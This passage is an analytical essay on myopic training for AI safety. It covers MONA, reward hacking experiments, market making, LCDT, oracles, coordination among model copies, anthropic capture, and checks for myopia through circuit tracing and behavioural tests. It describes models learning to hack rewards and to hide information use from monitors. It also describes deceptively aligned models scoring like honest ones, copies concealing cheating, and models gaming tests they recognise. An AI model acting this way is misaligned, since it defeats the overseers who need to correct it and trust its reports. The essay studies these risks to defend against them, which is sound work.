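Farquhar and colleagues found a similar problem in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let that copy decide on the loan, and used the result as the summary's approval score. Training no longer rewarded the model for cooperating with its own later step, but the model could raise its score by influencing the fixed copy. It learned to influence the copy, and the loan decisions depended on nationality again.

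They describe a range of ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer judges an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Imagines completing the task personally | The agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | Good actions that the overseer doesn't understand get low scores |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
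| Completes the task in a simulation | The agent can steer the overseer into finishing a hack |
| Lets the agent complete the task in a simulation | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Waits for the real result | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main experiments used the second method. The order mostly reflects reasoning, because they tested few of the others.

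In the interview, Filan put Ngo's novel-writing example to Lindner. Lindner accepted that a model that planned the propaganda from the start could get the best possible score with MONA. But he thought training was unlikely to produce such a model, because it proceeds by small changes, and the first steps of a hack usually look strange or useless to an overseer. Filan replied with an admittedly unrealistic story about an AI that makes chemicals and accidentally produces one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer imagines feeling pleased, approves, and so rewards a slightly stronger version next time. Every small change raises the score, so the model doesn't need a hidden plan at the start.

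Lindner answered that the overseer in this story had let the outcome influence the approval. Filan then said the problem would be an overseer who foresees the high reward but not how the agent would get it. An overseer who doesn't foresee the reward won't approve of the preparations for it, and one who foresees both will object. In the dangerous case, the agent might set up a company, and the overseer might correctly predict large profits without realizing that they would come from fraud. Lindner thought that a person thinking through a plan would rarely be in this position, but that a prediction market could be.

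This narrows the disagreement between Ngo and Shah to whether overseers can recognise useful steps without working backwards from a forecast of success. If they can, MONA keeps much of its protection. The more they rely on such forecasts, the more Ngo's objection applies. The loan experiment supports his warning about observed outcomes, but it did not test what happens when a person only imagines them.

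Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test imperfect overseers in the camera task. The original researchers had also trained small neural networks on this task, and Heath used their published data to confirm the contrast between the methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the estimates of two simple learned models. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack.

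The best of these agents never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the results come from single runs. An agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe, though it suggests that building a good overseer could be harder than limiting the horizon.

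### Planning inside a step

A single step in MONA can be a whole reply. In the programming task, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens per step, about 500 times the length of a planned line of verse. The whole reply receives one score, so training can reinforce the first word because it led to a good last paragraph. All the latent planning that researchers have found in language models would fit within one such step, and MONA doesn't discourage it.

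Farquhar and colleagues write that an agent trained myopically can still behave sensibly over long periods, just as language models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs. An agent also has to think about the future to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve of. MONA therefore does not require cognitive myopia, and the discovery that language models plan their rhymes does not undermine its main argument. That argument is about how training credits rewards to each step, which does not depend on whether the model chose its reply word by word or planned the ending first.

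MONA also permits some preparation between steps. When the model writes its program, it reads the tests it wrote earlier. Unless developers block the gradients, training on the program can change how the network processes those tests, so that their activations hold more of the information needed to write the program. This form of pre-caching makes the model better at using its earlier text, but the training still doesn't reward it for writing different tests.

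Better planning does matter if it lets a model fit a whole hack into one step, so MONA's protection depends on where developers divide the task. If they asked for the tests and the program in a single reply and scored them together, the model could write trivial tests and a program that passes them. This would be single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent.

### A model that already has aims of its own

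Lindner described MONA as a remedy for bad behaviour that training rewards. MONA does not directly address unwanted aims that a model brings from pretraining or acquires from how it generalises. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, using the example of a model whose developers have given it a character that pursues reward hacks for its own reasons.

The effect of training depends on how the aim affects the scores. Suppose the agent that writes tests already writes trivial ones 30% of the time because it is planning for an easy second step. If trivial tests score 0.8 and thorough ones 0.9, MONA will gradually reduce the habit. If both score 0.9, MONA has no systematic effect on the habit, which may stay near 30%. Ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen it in both cases, because the program scores higher when the tests are trivial.

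Farquhar and colleagues tested the favourable case by starting the camera task with a neural network that already blocked the camera every time. MONA removed that behaviour and taught the intended one in about as many training steps as it took to teach a new network. This is useful evidence that MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering a hack. But the network had learned a sequence of moves in a small grid and was not aware of being in training.

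A deceptively aligned model would know it was in training and could take the action with the highest approval at every step. It would then score the same as an honest model, so MONA would have nothing to correct. This training gives a model no reason to become deceptive, but it cannot be relied on to change a model that already is.

MONA might still help indirectly against deception. The loan experiment showed that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to use information without a monitor noticing. If MONA avoids teaching models to do this, people who read a model's written reasoning have a better chance of spotting a harmful plan.

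Even without any hidden aim, a short horizon does not guarantee better behaviour than a longer one. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a simple counterexample, and Lindner described it with rewards like these:

| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path, which is also the best overall. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. Only an agent that looks three steps ahead can see that the upper path is best and choose it for that reason. Similarly, a short-sighted agent could take the first step of a hack by accident, because that step happens to look good in the short run, and then find the rest of the hack within reach. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than an agent that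 searches for hacks, but because of this possibility they could not prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks. Lindner said they never found assumptions they were happy with that would give strong guarantees.

### How much ability would developers give up?

A theoretical result counts against Ngo's complaint about lost performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for an action equals the total reward an expert could expect to earn after it, an agent that maximises the MONA objective perfectly will do at least as well as the expert from any starting point. The agent can always do what the expert would have done, and it chooses another action whenever that action has a higher value. If the approval comes from the best possible strategy, the agent's strategy will also be the best possible. But the proof assumes that the overseer's estimates are exact, and Ngo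 argued mostly that those estimates would be hard to make.

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to many experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would have great difficulty learning such a move, because no overseer would have expected it to be good.

Filan, who follows computer Go, was less pessimistic. Lee thought hard about the move and did not dismiss it, and commentators found it strange but not foolish. Other discoveries by Go programs make sense to people only after they have looked about ten moves further ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgement to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expected MONA to miss some brilliant moves but still play well above human level, because people can recognise good ideas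 they could not have had themselves. For example, he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to write one.

Nobody has measured how much performance short-sighted training loses in realistic work. In the programming task, MONA produced better programs than ordinary reinforcement learning, but the researchers had chosen a task where cheating was easy. Far-sighted training would have had the advantage if the reward had been hard to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still notice and correct most reward hacking. They proposed it for later systems whose reward hacking people might miss, and for earlier cases in which even a few hidden failures would be unacceptable.

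Something close to MONA was already common when the MONA paper was written. Lindner pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots more helpful, usually rewards one response at a time based on someone's opinion of it. Developers have to decide whether to keep rewarding agents this way when they do long tasks, or to reward them for the final result.

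### Choosing the length of a step

Lindner gave the example of a research agent that could work for a day before anyone judged the result. With MONA, developers might instead stop it after an hour and judge whether its approach was sound. He advised making each step as long as possible without giving the model time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse. Developers would have to estimate that limit by considering how a model might do harm and testing how well their overseers judge work of different lengths.

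Shorter steps make single-step hacks easier to catch, because the model has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and less time to reach a situation that people don't understand. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. MONA did not prevent this, but an overseer could inspect the program as a single piece of text, and the length penalty discouraged this kind of hack. Other single-step hacks are harder to fix. Flattery, for example, can fit into a sentence, so no practical step would be short enough to exclude it.

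Developers can also let the agent optimise over a few steps and use approval only for later ones. This gives full weight to rewards within those few steps and none to rewards after them, whereas discounting reduces the weight of later rewards gradually. In a version of the camera task where the agent needed two or three boxes to block the view, it could safely optimise further ahead than when one box was enough. But the designers knew how many moves it took to block the camera, whereas with a real agent they would have to guess the length of the shortest harmful plan.

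That guess becomes harder as models improve. A weak model may be unable to do much damage in an hour, while a stronger one could find a hack, carry it out and hide the evidence in that time. Farquhar and colleagues expect that strongly superhuman systems might need very short steps, but do not know how short. Such short steps would require more judgements from the overseer and leave less room for strategies the overseer had not thought of.

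## Which safety proposals need a model that is myopic in its own reasoning?

MONA limits what training rewards, but not how the model reasons. Other proposals need the trained model itself to be myopic, so the discovery that language models plan ahead seems to be a bigger problem for them. The table lists four of these proposals.

| Proposal | What developers would build | What the model must never do |
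|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | A model that imitates a person who has AI help | Answer worse now to make later answers easier to imitate |
| AI safety via market making | A model that predicts what a person would conclude after hearing every argument | Save arguments for later, or make a prediction in order to bring it about |
| Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) | An agent that assumes it cannot influence other agents | Choose an action for its effect on another agent |
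| Consequence-blind oracle | A predictor that ignores the effects of its own answers | Choose an answer for what it will cause |

These four requirements restrict what the model values or tries to influence, not what it thinks about, so a model could plan a line of verse and still meet them. However, its planning makes it harder to check whether it meets them.

### Imitating a person who has help

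In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with help from the current version of a model. To decide whether a city should build a bridge, for example, the person might ask the model about traffic and costs and combine the replies. Developers then train the model to give the person's final answer on its own. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. If every round worked perfectly, the model would come to imitate HCH, an imagined setup in which a person consults copies of themselves.

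Training compares the model's answer with one that the person wrote separately. Nobody judges how good the model's answer seems, so being persuasive doesn't help the model in that comparison. Hubinger sees this as the defining difference from approval-based training.

The model can still influence later comparisons, because the person consults it. Suppose it could reply either that traffic depends on four uncertain developments or that traffic will double. The careful reply would lead the person to write a long, qualified answer about the bridge, which is harder to match than the short answer they would write after the crude reply. A model minimizing its total loss over many questions might therefore give the crude reply, while a value-myopic model would give the careful one if it was closer to what the person would have said about traffic. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a similar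 case, in which a model gives someone a simple plan because their actions in carrying it out will be easier to imitate.

Imitative amplification needs value myopia across questions, which still allows planning within an answer. If the person being imitated would spend three sentences building up to a conclusion, a good imitator has to anticipate that conclusion while writing the first sentence.

In a comment on Hubinger's post, Edouard Harris explained the role of myopia by imagining a trustworthy man called Bob. If a copy of Bob's brain could run a million times faster than normal, it could do a million years of thinking in one year. Nobody can copy his brain, but developers might train a model to imitate what he says. In Harris's account, myopia only keeps the copying process from adding long-term motives that Bob doesn't have. It doesn't make Bob wise or prevent other errors in the copy.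 A model that saw people buying paperclips and concluded that they wanted as many as possible could be dangerous even if it were myopic.

Hubinger thinks that imitating HCH is probably not powerful enough for the most demanding tasks. He suggested that a model could instead score each hypothesis on how plausible HCH finds it before seeing the data and how well it fits the data, then output the one with the highest product. A hypothesis that scored 0.2 for plausibility and 0.5 for fit would beat one that scored 0.6 and 0.1, since 0.10 is more than 0.06. He considers this objective safe only for a myopic system.

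### Predicting where an argument will end

*AI safety via market making* proposes training two models together. A market maker predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of a discussion. A trader then writes an argument to move that prediction as far as possible in either direction.

Suppose the market maker predicts a 40% chance that the person will favour the bridge. The trader's first argument is that ambulances would arrive sooner. The prediction rises to 70%, and the trader receives a reward of 0.30. Its second argument is that the ground is unstable. The prediction falls to 55%, and the trader receives another 0.15. The discussion ends when no argument changes the prediction further. Training scores the market maker against the person's final view, so it should learn to predict 55% from the start. Developers then discard the trader and use the market maker to answer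 questions.

The name "market making" comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Someone able to raise the event's probability from 40% to 70% could buy shares at 40 cents and expect to make 30 cents on each. In market making, the event is the person agreeing, and the trader influences it with arguments. A stable prediction should therefore already account for every argument the trader could make.

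This would not work with a far-sighted trader. Katja Grace had earlier proposed paying a liar for any information that changes your mind, but Paul Christiano concluded that a far-sighted liar would split its information into tiny pieces to earn more. A trader could also earn more by sometimes staying silent. Suppose one argument always moves people from 50% to 90%. If the trader always gives it, the market maker learns to predict 90% immediately, and the trader earns nothing. But if the trader gives it only half the time, the market maker's best starting prediction is 70%, and the trader keeps earning 0.20 whenever it speaks.

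A critic noted that a trader interested only in the present step might also choose this policy if it reasoned that the market maker's prediction depended on what traders like itself usually do. Hubinger replied that he would call such a trader non-myopic. A myopic trader, in his sense, takes the prediction as given and makes the argument that moves it most. His definition therefore restricts how the trader reasons about itself as well as what it values.

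Planning a few words or a line ahead does not violate the myopia requirement, because each step in market making is a whole argument. The trader can plan its last sentence before writing its first, and it has to predict how the market maker will respond. It must not weaken its current argument to gain from a later one.

The market maker also needs consequence-blindness. Its predictions affect which arguments the trader makes, and those arguments affect the person's final view. If the market maker took this into account, it could choose a prediction that led the trader to make an argument that left the person almost certain, because a near-certain view is easy to predict. Hubinger expects the models to exploit weaknesses in the person's judgement even if they have both forms of myopia. He considers this a serious problem, but less serious than deception.

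Market making may also be less powerful than safety through debate, where two AI systems argue against each other. One commenter gave the example of adding a long list of numbers when each argument can state the sum of only two. Debaters can narrow their disagreement to a single sum, so a list of 1,024 numbers takes about ten rounds, whereas market making would require showing the person about a thousand arguments. Hubinger replied that the trader could shorten the discussion by citing the market maker's predictions about other arguments.

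*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models. Each model optimises its trades one step at a time, which the paper describes as a way to enforce myopia. But the trading rule controls only the payoff from each trade, so a model could still take later trades into account if its earlier training had given it longer-term goals.

### An agent that assumes it has no influence over others

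An ordinary agent predicts how others will respond to each of its possible actions, then takes the action with the best expected result. An LCDT agent can still predict what others will do, but it treats their behaviour as independent of its own choice.

Suppose an AI system wants to keep a programmer from inspecting its code. The chance of an inspection is 90% if it reports a fault and 10% if it reports none. An ordinary agent sees that hiding a fault would help. An LCDT agent assumes the same chance, say 50%, whichever report it makes, so it sees no benefit in lying. This holds even if the agent has long-term goals and reasons many steps ahead. LCDT therefore requires an agent to ignore only the effects of its actions that pass through other agents.

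The same assumption rules out a lot of useful behaviour. An LCDT agent would have no reason to shout a warning to a pedestrian, for instance, because it would not expect the pedestrian to react. Hubinger presented LCDT as a proof of concept for a system that only imitates HCH and so doesn't need to influence anyone. He claimed that it also prevents a system from bargaining with its copies, rewriting itself as a different kind of agent or creating far-sighted agents. He thought its main drawback was that designers have to specify what counts as an agent, which complicates the theory. He expected a better version to draw a boundary between the system and the world and to define the goal entirely in terms of the output that crosses it.

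Whether LCDT allows a language model to plan a rhyme depends on what counts as an agent. If the whole model is one agent, it can prepare for its own later words. If each forward pass is a separate agent, a pass cannot choose "starving" to help a later pass write "rabbit". It could still choose "starving" because a poet would probably write that word there, and pretraining rewards only predicting the next word.

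### Forecasts that ignore their own effects

A consequence-blind oracle chooses its answers without regard to their effects. One version, the counterfactual oracle, predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer. If a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month as long as no forecast appears, a counterfactual oracle answers 2%. A predictor that selects answers only for accuracy could instead answer 99%, because that forecast could lead customers to withdraw their money and so make the bank fail.

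The purpose of such a system is to look ahead, so planning alone cannot break the requirement. The mathematics of text prediction also supports this. The log probability of a passage is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An ideal predictor of existing text therefore gives the same probabilities whether developers minimise its loss on each next token separately or on the whole passage. The model fails the requirement only if it departs from those probabilities to make something happen.

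The bias that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in the coin-flip experiment is therefore a bigger problem for this proposal than rhyme planning, because an oracle with that bias would give wrong forecasts whether or not it planned. The pretrained version showed little sign of the bias, so pretrained models look more suitable as oracles than the assistants trained from them.

Value-myopic forecasters could still help with distant questions. Redwood Research suggests linking short-term forecasts in a chain. To find out whether a policy will succeed in two years, developers could score each month's forecast against the next month's and the last one against the real result. A system that cared about only one month would then have a reason to make a good two-year forecast. But if copies of the same model made all the forecasts, they could all say 50%, and each forecast except the last would match the next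 one perfectly. The copies would need a way to coordinate, but they would not need to care about the future.

### How copies could coordinate without caring about the future

The button example shows how such coordination could arise. Pressing the button earns 1 point now and costs the agent in the next episode 10 points. An agent that is certain its predecessor made the same choice does better to refrain, but it doesn't need to be certain. Let s be the probability that the predecessor chose as the present agent does. The expected scores are:

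Press: 1 − 10s

Refrain: −10(1 − s)

Refraining is better whenever s is above 0.55, so an agent has reason to refrain even if it believes its copies are only slightly more likely than not to choose as it does. Philosophers and decision theorists call this kind of cooperation superrationality.

An agent that uses causal decision theory would reason differently, because it counts only the effects that its action causes. Pressing the button now cannot change what the predecessor did, so pressing leaves the agent 1 point better off whatever its predecessor chose. Two agents with the same value myopia can therefore behave in opposite ways if they use different decision theories.

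Uncertainty about one's own position can have a similar effect. *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates this with a game between two selfish players, Alice and Bob, in which there is a 50% chance that the rules swap their actions:

| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Alice's score without swaps | Alice's average score with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 0.5 |
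| Defect | Cooperate | 2 | 0.5 |
| Defect | Defect | −1 | −1 |

Alice never does better by cooperating unless there are swaps, which make cooperating better for her whatever Bob does, even though she still cares only about her own score in this one game. A model that cannot distinguish training from deployment is similarly uncertain which role its choice will play. It might accept a worse result in one role because of the benefit it would get in the other.

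The essay's third case has two buttons. STOP ends the environment and gives the present agent 1 point. DEFERENCE takes 1 point from the present agent and gives the previous agent 10. Once an agent exists, it might as well press STOP. But it might suspect that it is a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist, so it might press DEFERENCE to pass the test. Similarly, a deployed model might serve the goals of earlier versions because it thinks it would not have been deployed otherwise.

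Unlike planning a rhyme, all these cases require a model to reason about other instances of itself or about where it is. *Strangers to Themselves* also found that current models predicted their own behaviour poorly, though a model could know that its copies share its parameters even if it couldn't predict what they would do.

A model might also count its copies as part of itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a March 2026 post, points out that people usually refer to an AI by a single model name, and that developers try to give all its instances the same character. A model that wants reward for "itself" may therefore start out wanting it for every instance. Suppose that after a model does a task, developers reward it in a separate episode for honestly explaining how it did the task. A model that cares only about reward in the present episode would confess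 to cheating, but one that cares about reward for all its instances might keep quiet so that developers don't remove the opportunity to cheat.

That silence would reduce the model's reward, so training with interacting episodes should discourage caring about other episodes, unless the model hides it. For models that want reward for its own sake, the post tentatively gives a 55% chance that they care only about the present episode, 25% that they care about other episodes and hide this during training, and 20% that they care about other episodes but don't hide it. These are two researchers' subjective estimates, but they suggest that per-episode value myopia is not a safe assumption even for models that seek only reward.

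### A deliberately limited decision theory

*Open Problems with Myopia* proposes a remedy that it calls dumb decision theory. An agent that followed it would:

- always defect against copies of itself
- cheat on any bargain that depends on agents predicting each other, and be unable to commit itself in advance
- never doubt who or where it is
- never pay a cost because of what a simulation of it might show
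- never turn itself into an agent without these limits, or create one.

According to the essay, causal decision theory meets the first, second and fourth conditions and might meet the third. It fails the last because a causal agent can see that agents willing to make such bargains often do better, which gives it a reason to become one.

One commenter found it alarming that people might have to control an AI more capable than themselves by keeping it dumb in certain ways. The reply was that such an agent would not be dumb by its own standards. It would think that agents who cooperated with their copies were giving up points for nothing. The commenter also objected that the third condition isn't enough, because an agent can be certain about its position and still believe it is in a simulation. It would have to believe specifically that it lives in an original world, which no other intelligence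 arranged, and nobody can yet shape an AI's beliefs so precisely. The commenter thought that building such an agent would probably be about as hard as aligning an AI.

Another commenter is more optimistic about ordinary training. They argue that policy-gradient methods already teach reward-seeking agents to defect against copies and refuse to pay for simulated tests, if training includes similar situations. Selecting among whole agents could instead teach them to cooperate, as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The commenter sees less protection against agents that are unsure where they are. They also consider the ban on self-modification hard to guarantee, because long-term values seem likely to prevail once a model reasons for long enough.

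Training on situations of this kind might therefore produce some of the required behaviour, but it leaves two important conditions open. A model that can reconsider its own decision theory may not keep the one it learned.

### Rewards from whoever ends up in power

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research explored a related danger in a February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* According to Redwood Research's later summary, whoever eventually gains power will probably use a little of it to reward AI systems that helped, because such rewards require almost no resources. An AI that expects this may start helping the likely winner, even if that winner has never communicated with it.

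One way to compensate an AI is to reward its past actions. An AI that cares only about the reward for its current action, but not about when that reward arrives, is myopic about actions but not about calendar time. A promise of reward in ten years could still influence it. Redwood Research expects many reward-seeking goals to be short-sighted in calendar time too, because training only rewarded fairly immediate consequences, and an AI with such a goal would ignore the promise.

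The other way, called anthropic capture, could influence even them. A future power could run many simulations of the AI's present situation and give immediate rewards inside them, so the AI would have to consider whether it was in one.

Suppose the AI loses 1 point if it helps a rival in the real world and gains 1 point if it does so in a simulation. Helping then raises its expected score if the chance of being simulated is above 50%. The AI assigns a 5% chance to a scenario in which somebody runs 99 simulations of this moment. If it keeps that scenario at 5% and treats itself as equally likely to be any of the 100 copies, its chance of being simulated is about 5%. If it instead weights each scenario by the number of copies of itself, the chance is about 83%. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, so a value-myopic model's loyalty could depend on which one it uses.

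Redwood Research considers this threat plausible but quite uncertain. It suggests countermeasures such as making it look likely that the developers will stay in control, and watching a model's reasoning for signs that it is considering anyone else's rewards. Developers could also train copies of a model in situations that look identical but have rewards set by different people, then deploy only the copy that learned from the developers' own rewards. The aim is to teach models to respond only to incentives that the developers control. The threat requires models to reason in sophisticated ways about simulations, and planning a sentence ahead is not evidence that a model does this.

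### What an inspector would have to find

Value myopia and consequence-blindness aren't visible in a model's behaviour, so someone has to verify them. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that rewarding myopic behaviour is unlikely to be enough, and that developers will probably need to inspect the model's internals.

Hubinger expected per-step myopia to be easier to verify than per-episode myopia. For a language model that writes one token per step, the simplest check would be to show that the network computes nothing about later tokens. Learned planning makes this check unusable. Features for later words, such as "rabbit" and "accountant", would make a model fail even if it optimized only for its next token, and similar features would make any capable model fail.

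Using longer steps doesn't restore the simple check. In market making, an inspector would have to ignore the trader's planning within an argument and its predictions about the response, and look only for plans that hold something back for a later argument. The inspector would therefore have to find where the planning stops, which is what Hubinger thought would make per-episode myopia hard to check. Per-step myopia may still be easier to verify because a step is shorter than an episode, but it loses much of its advantage.

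A replacement would have to detect how thoughts about the future affect the model's choices. In the button example, an inspector could find the model's representation of the next episode's penalty, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's choice changed. A value-myopic model might represent the penalty accurately and still press the button every time. To test for consequence-blindness, the inspector would change what the model expected its answer to cause while keeping the correct answer the same.

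Current evidence, such as the experiment with "accountant", does not yet cast doubt on value myopia. The features for the planned noun make "an" more likely, but "an" is also the best prediction of the next word, so the model loses no accuracy by predicting it. Value myopia would be in doubt if features for a later word pushed the model towards a worse prediction now because of what came afterwards. Even then, the inspector would have to rule out pre-caching, which can reduce present accuracy just by using up capacity.

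*AI safety via market making* suggests having the market maker inspect both itself and the trader, using tools that show what happens inside a network. Developers would ask it what a person would conclude about their internal workings, and training would penalise signs of non-myopic optimisation. Because the market maker would be inspecting itself, the method relies on catching such optimisation before the model can deceive. Penalising the signs it finds could also favour non-myopic reasoning that it cannot detect.

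### What circuit tracing covers and costs

The most detailed method available for finding plans is circuit tracing, which maps how a model's features influence each other and its output. Hanna and Ameisen describe their work on Qwen-3 as the largest study of this kind on open models. They needed a separate transcoder for each layer of each model. Transcoders were available for models with up to 14 billion parameters, so they could study the 32-billion-parameter model only through its inputs and outputs.

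Each circuit explains one prediction from one prompt, so an inspector would need 1,000 circuits to cover a 1,000-token reply completely. A person also has to interpret the features in each circuit and group similar ones, although Hanna and Ameisen automated part of the search.

The researchers' automated search counted a feature as relevant to planning if it was active just before the article and either made the planned noun more likely or had that noun in at least five of the ten texts that activated it most. The search worked because the researchers already knew the noun, but an inspector looking for an unknown plan would not know what to search for. Examining the features themselves would help little, since the "accountant" feature seems to represent accountants in general, not specifically a plan to mention one.

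The method also takes as given which earlier positions the model's attention reads. This lets it calculate the direct effects between features exactly, but it doesn't explain why attention reads from those positions. In Gemma 3 27B, attention heads carry the rhyme information to the line break, so the method could miss part of how a plan works.

Finding a plan therefore shows that one exists, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence of absence. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a harmful long-range plan. The inspector's method detects half of such plans and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance only to about 11%. Ten clean results would lower it to about 1 in 4,000 if the method missed plans at random. But if the method misses plans because it cannot detect the form they take, repeating it adds no evidence and the chance stays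 at about 11%.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Behavioural tests take less work and can be used on models of any size, but a capable model may realise that it is being tested. In the button test, a value-myopic model presses the button to get the point. A far-sighted model that suspects a test also presses it, because appearing myopic will help it pass and reach deployment. Inspectors therefore learn something when a model refrains, but they learn little from a press about the models they most need to catch.

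Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control over its parameters and training process inside an isolated container. A model that wants only reward on the present episode should set its reward to the maximum, even if developers will then never deploy it. A model with longer-term aims has a reason to hold back. The test depends on the model believing the offer, but the model may suspect that developers will stop it as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away. If developers train against such behaviour, the model may learn only to distrust the next offer.

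A record of honesty could make these offers more believable, but withdrawing every model that fails the test would still favour models that don't believe the offers.

Højmark and colleagues' method for measuring reward-seeking may be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because it changes the model's beliefs through training instead of describing a test in the prompt. Researchers could adapt it to measure how far ahead a model's concern extends. They would train one copy on documents saying that a certain coding style will benefit later instances of the model, and another on documents saying that the opposite style will. Both sets would state that the choice doesn't affect reward in the current episode. A model with per-episode value myopia should write in the same style either way, so a difference between the copies would suggest that the model cares about later episodes or reasons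 about copies of itself. Little or no difference would be reassuring only if the researchers had first confirmed that both copies had absorbed the beliefs.
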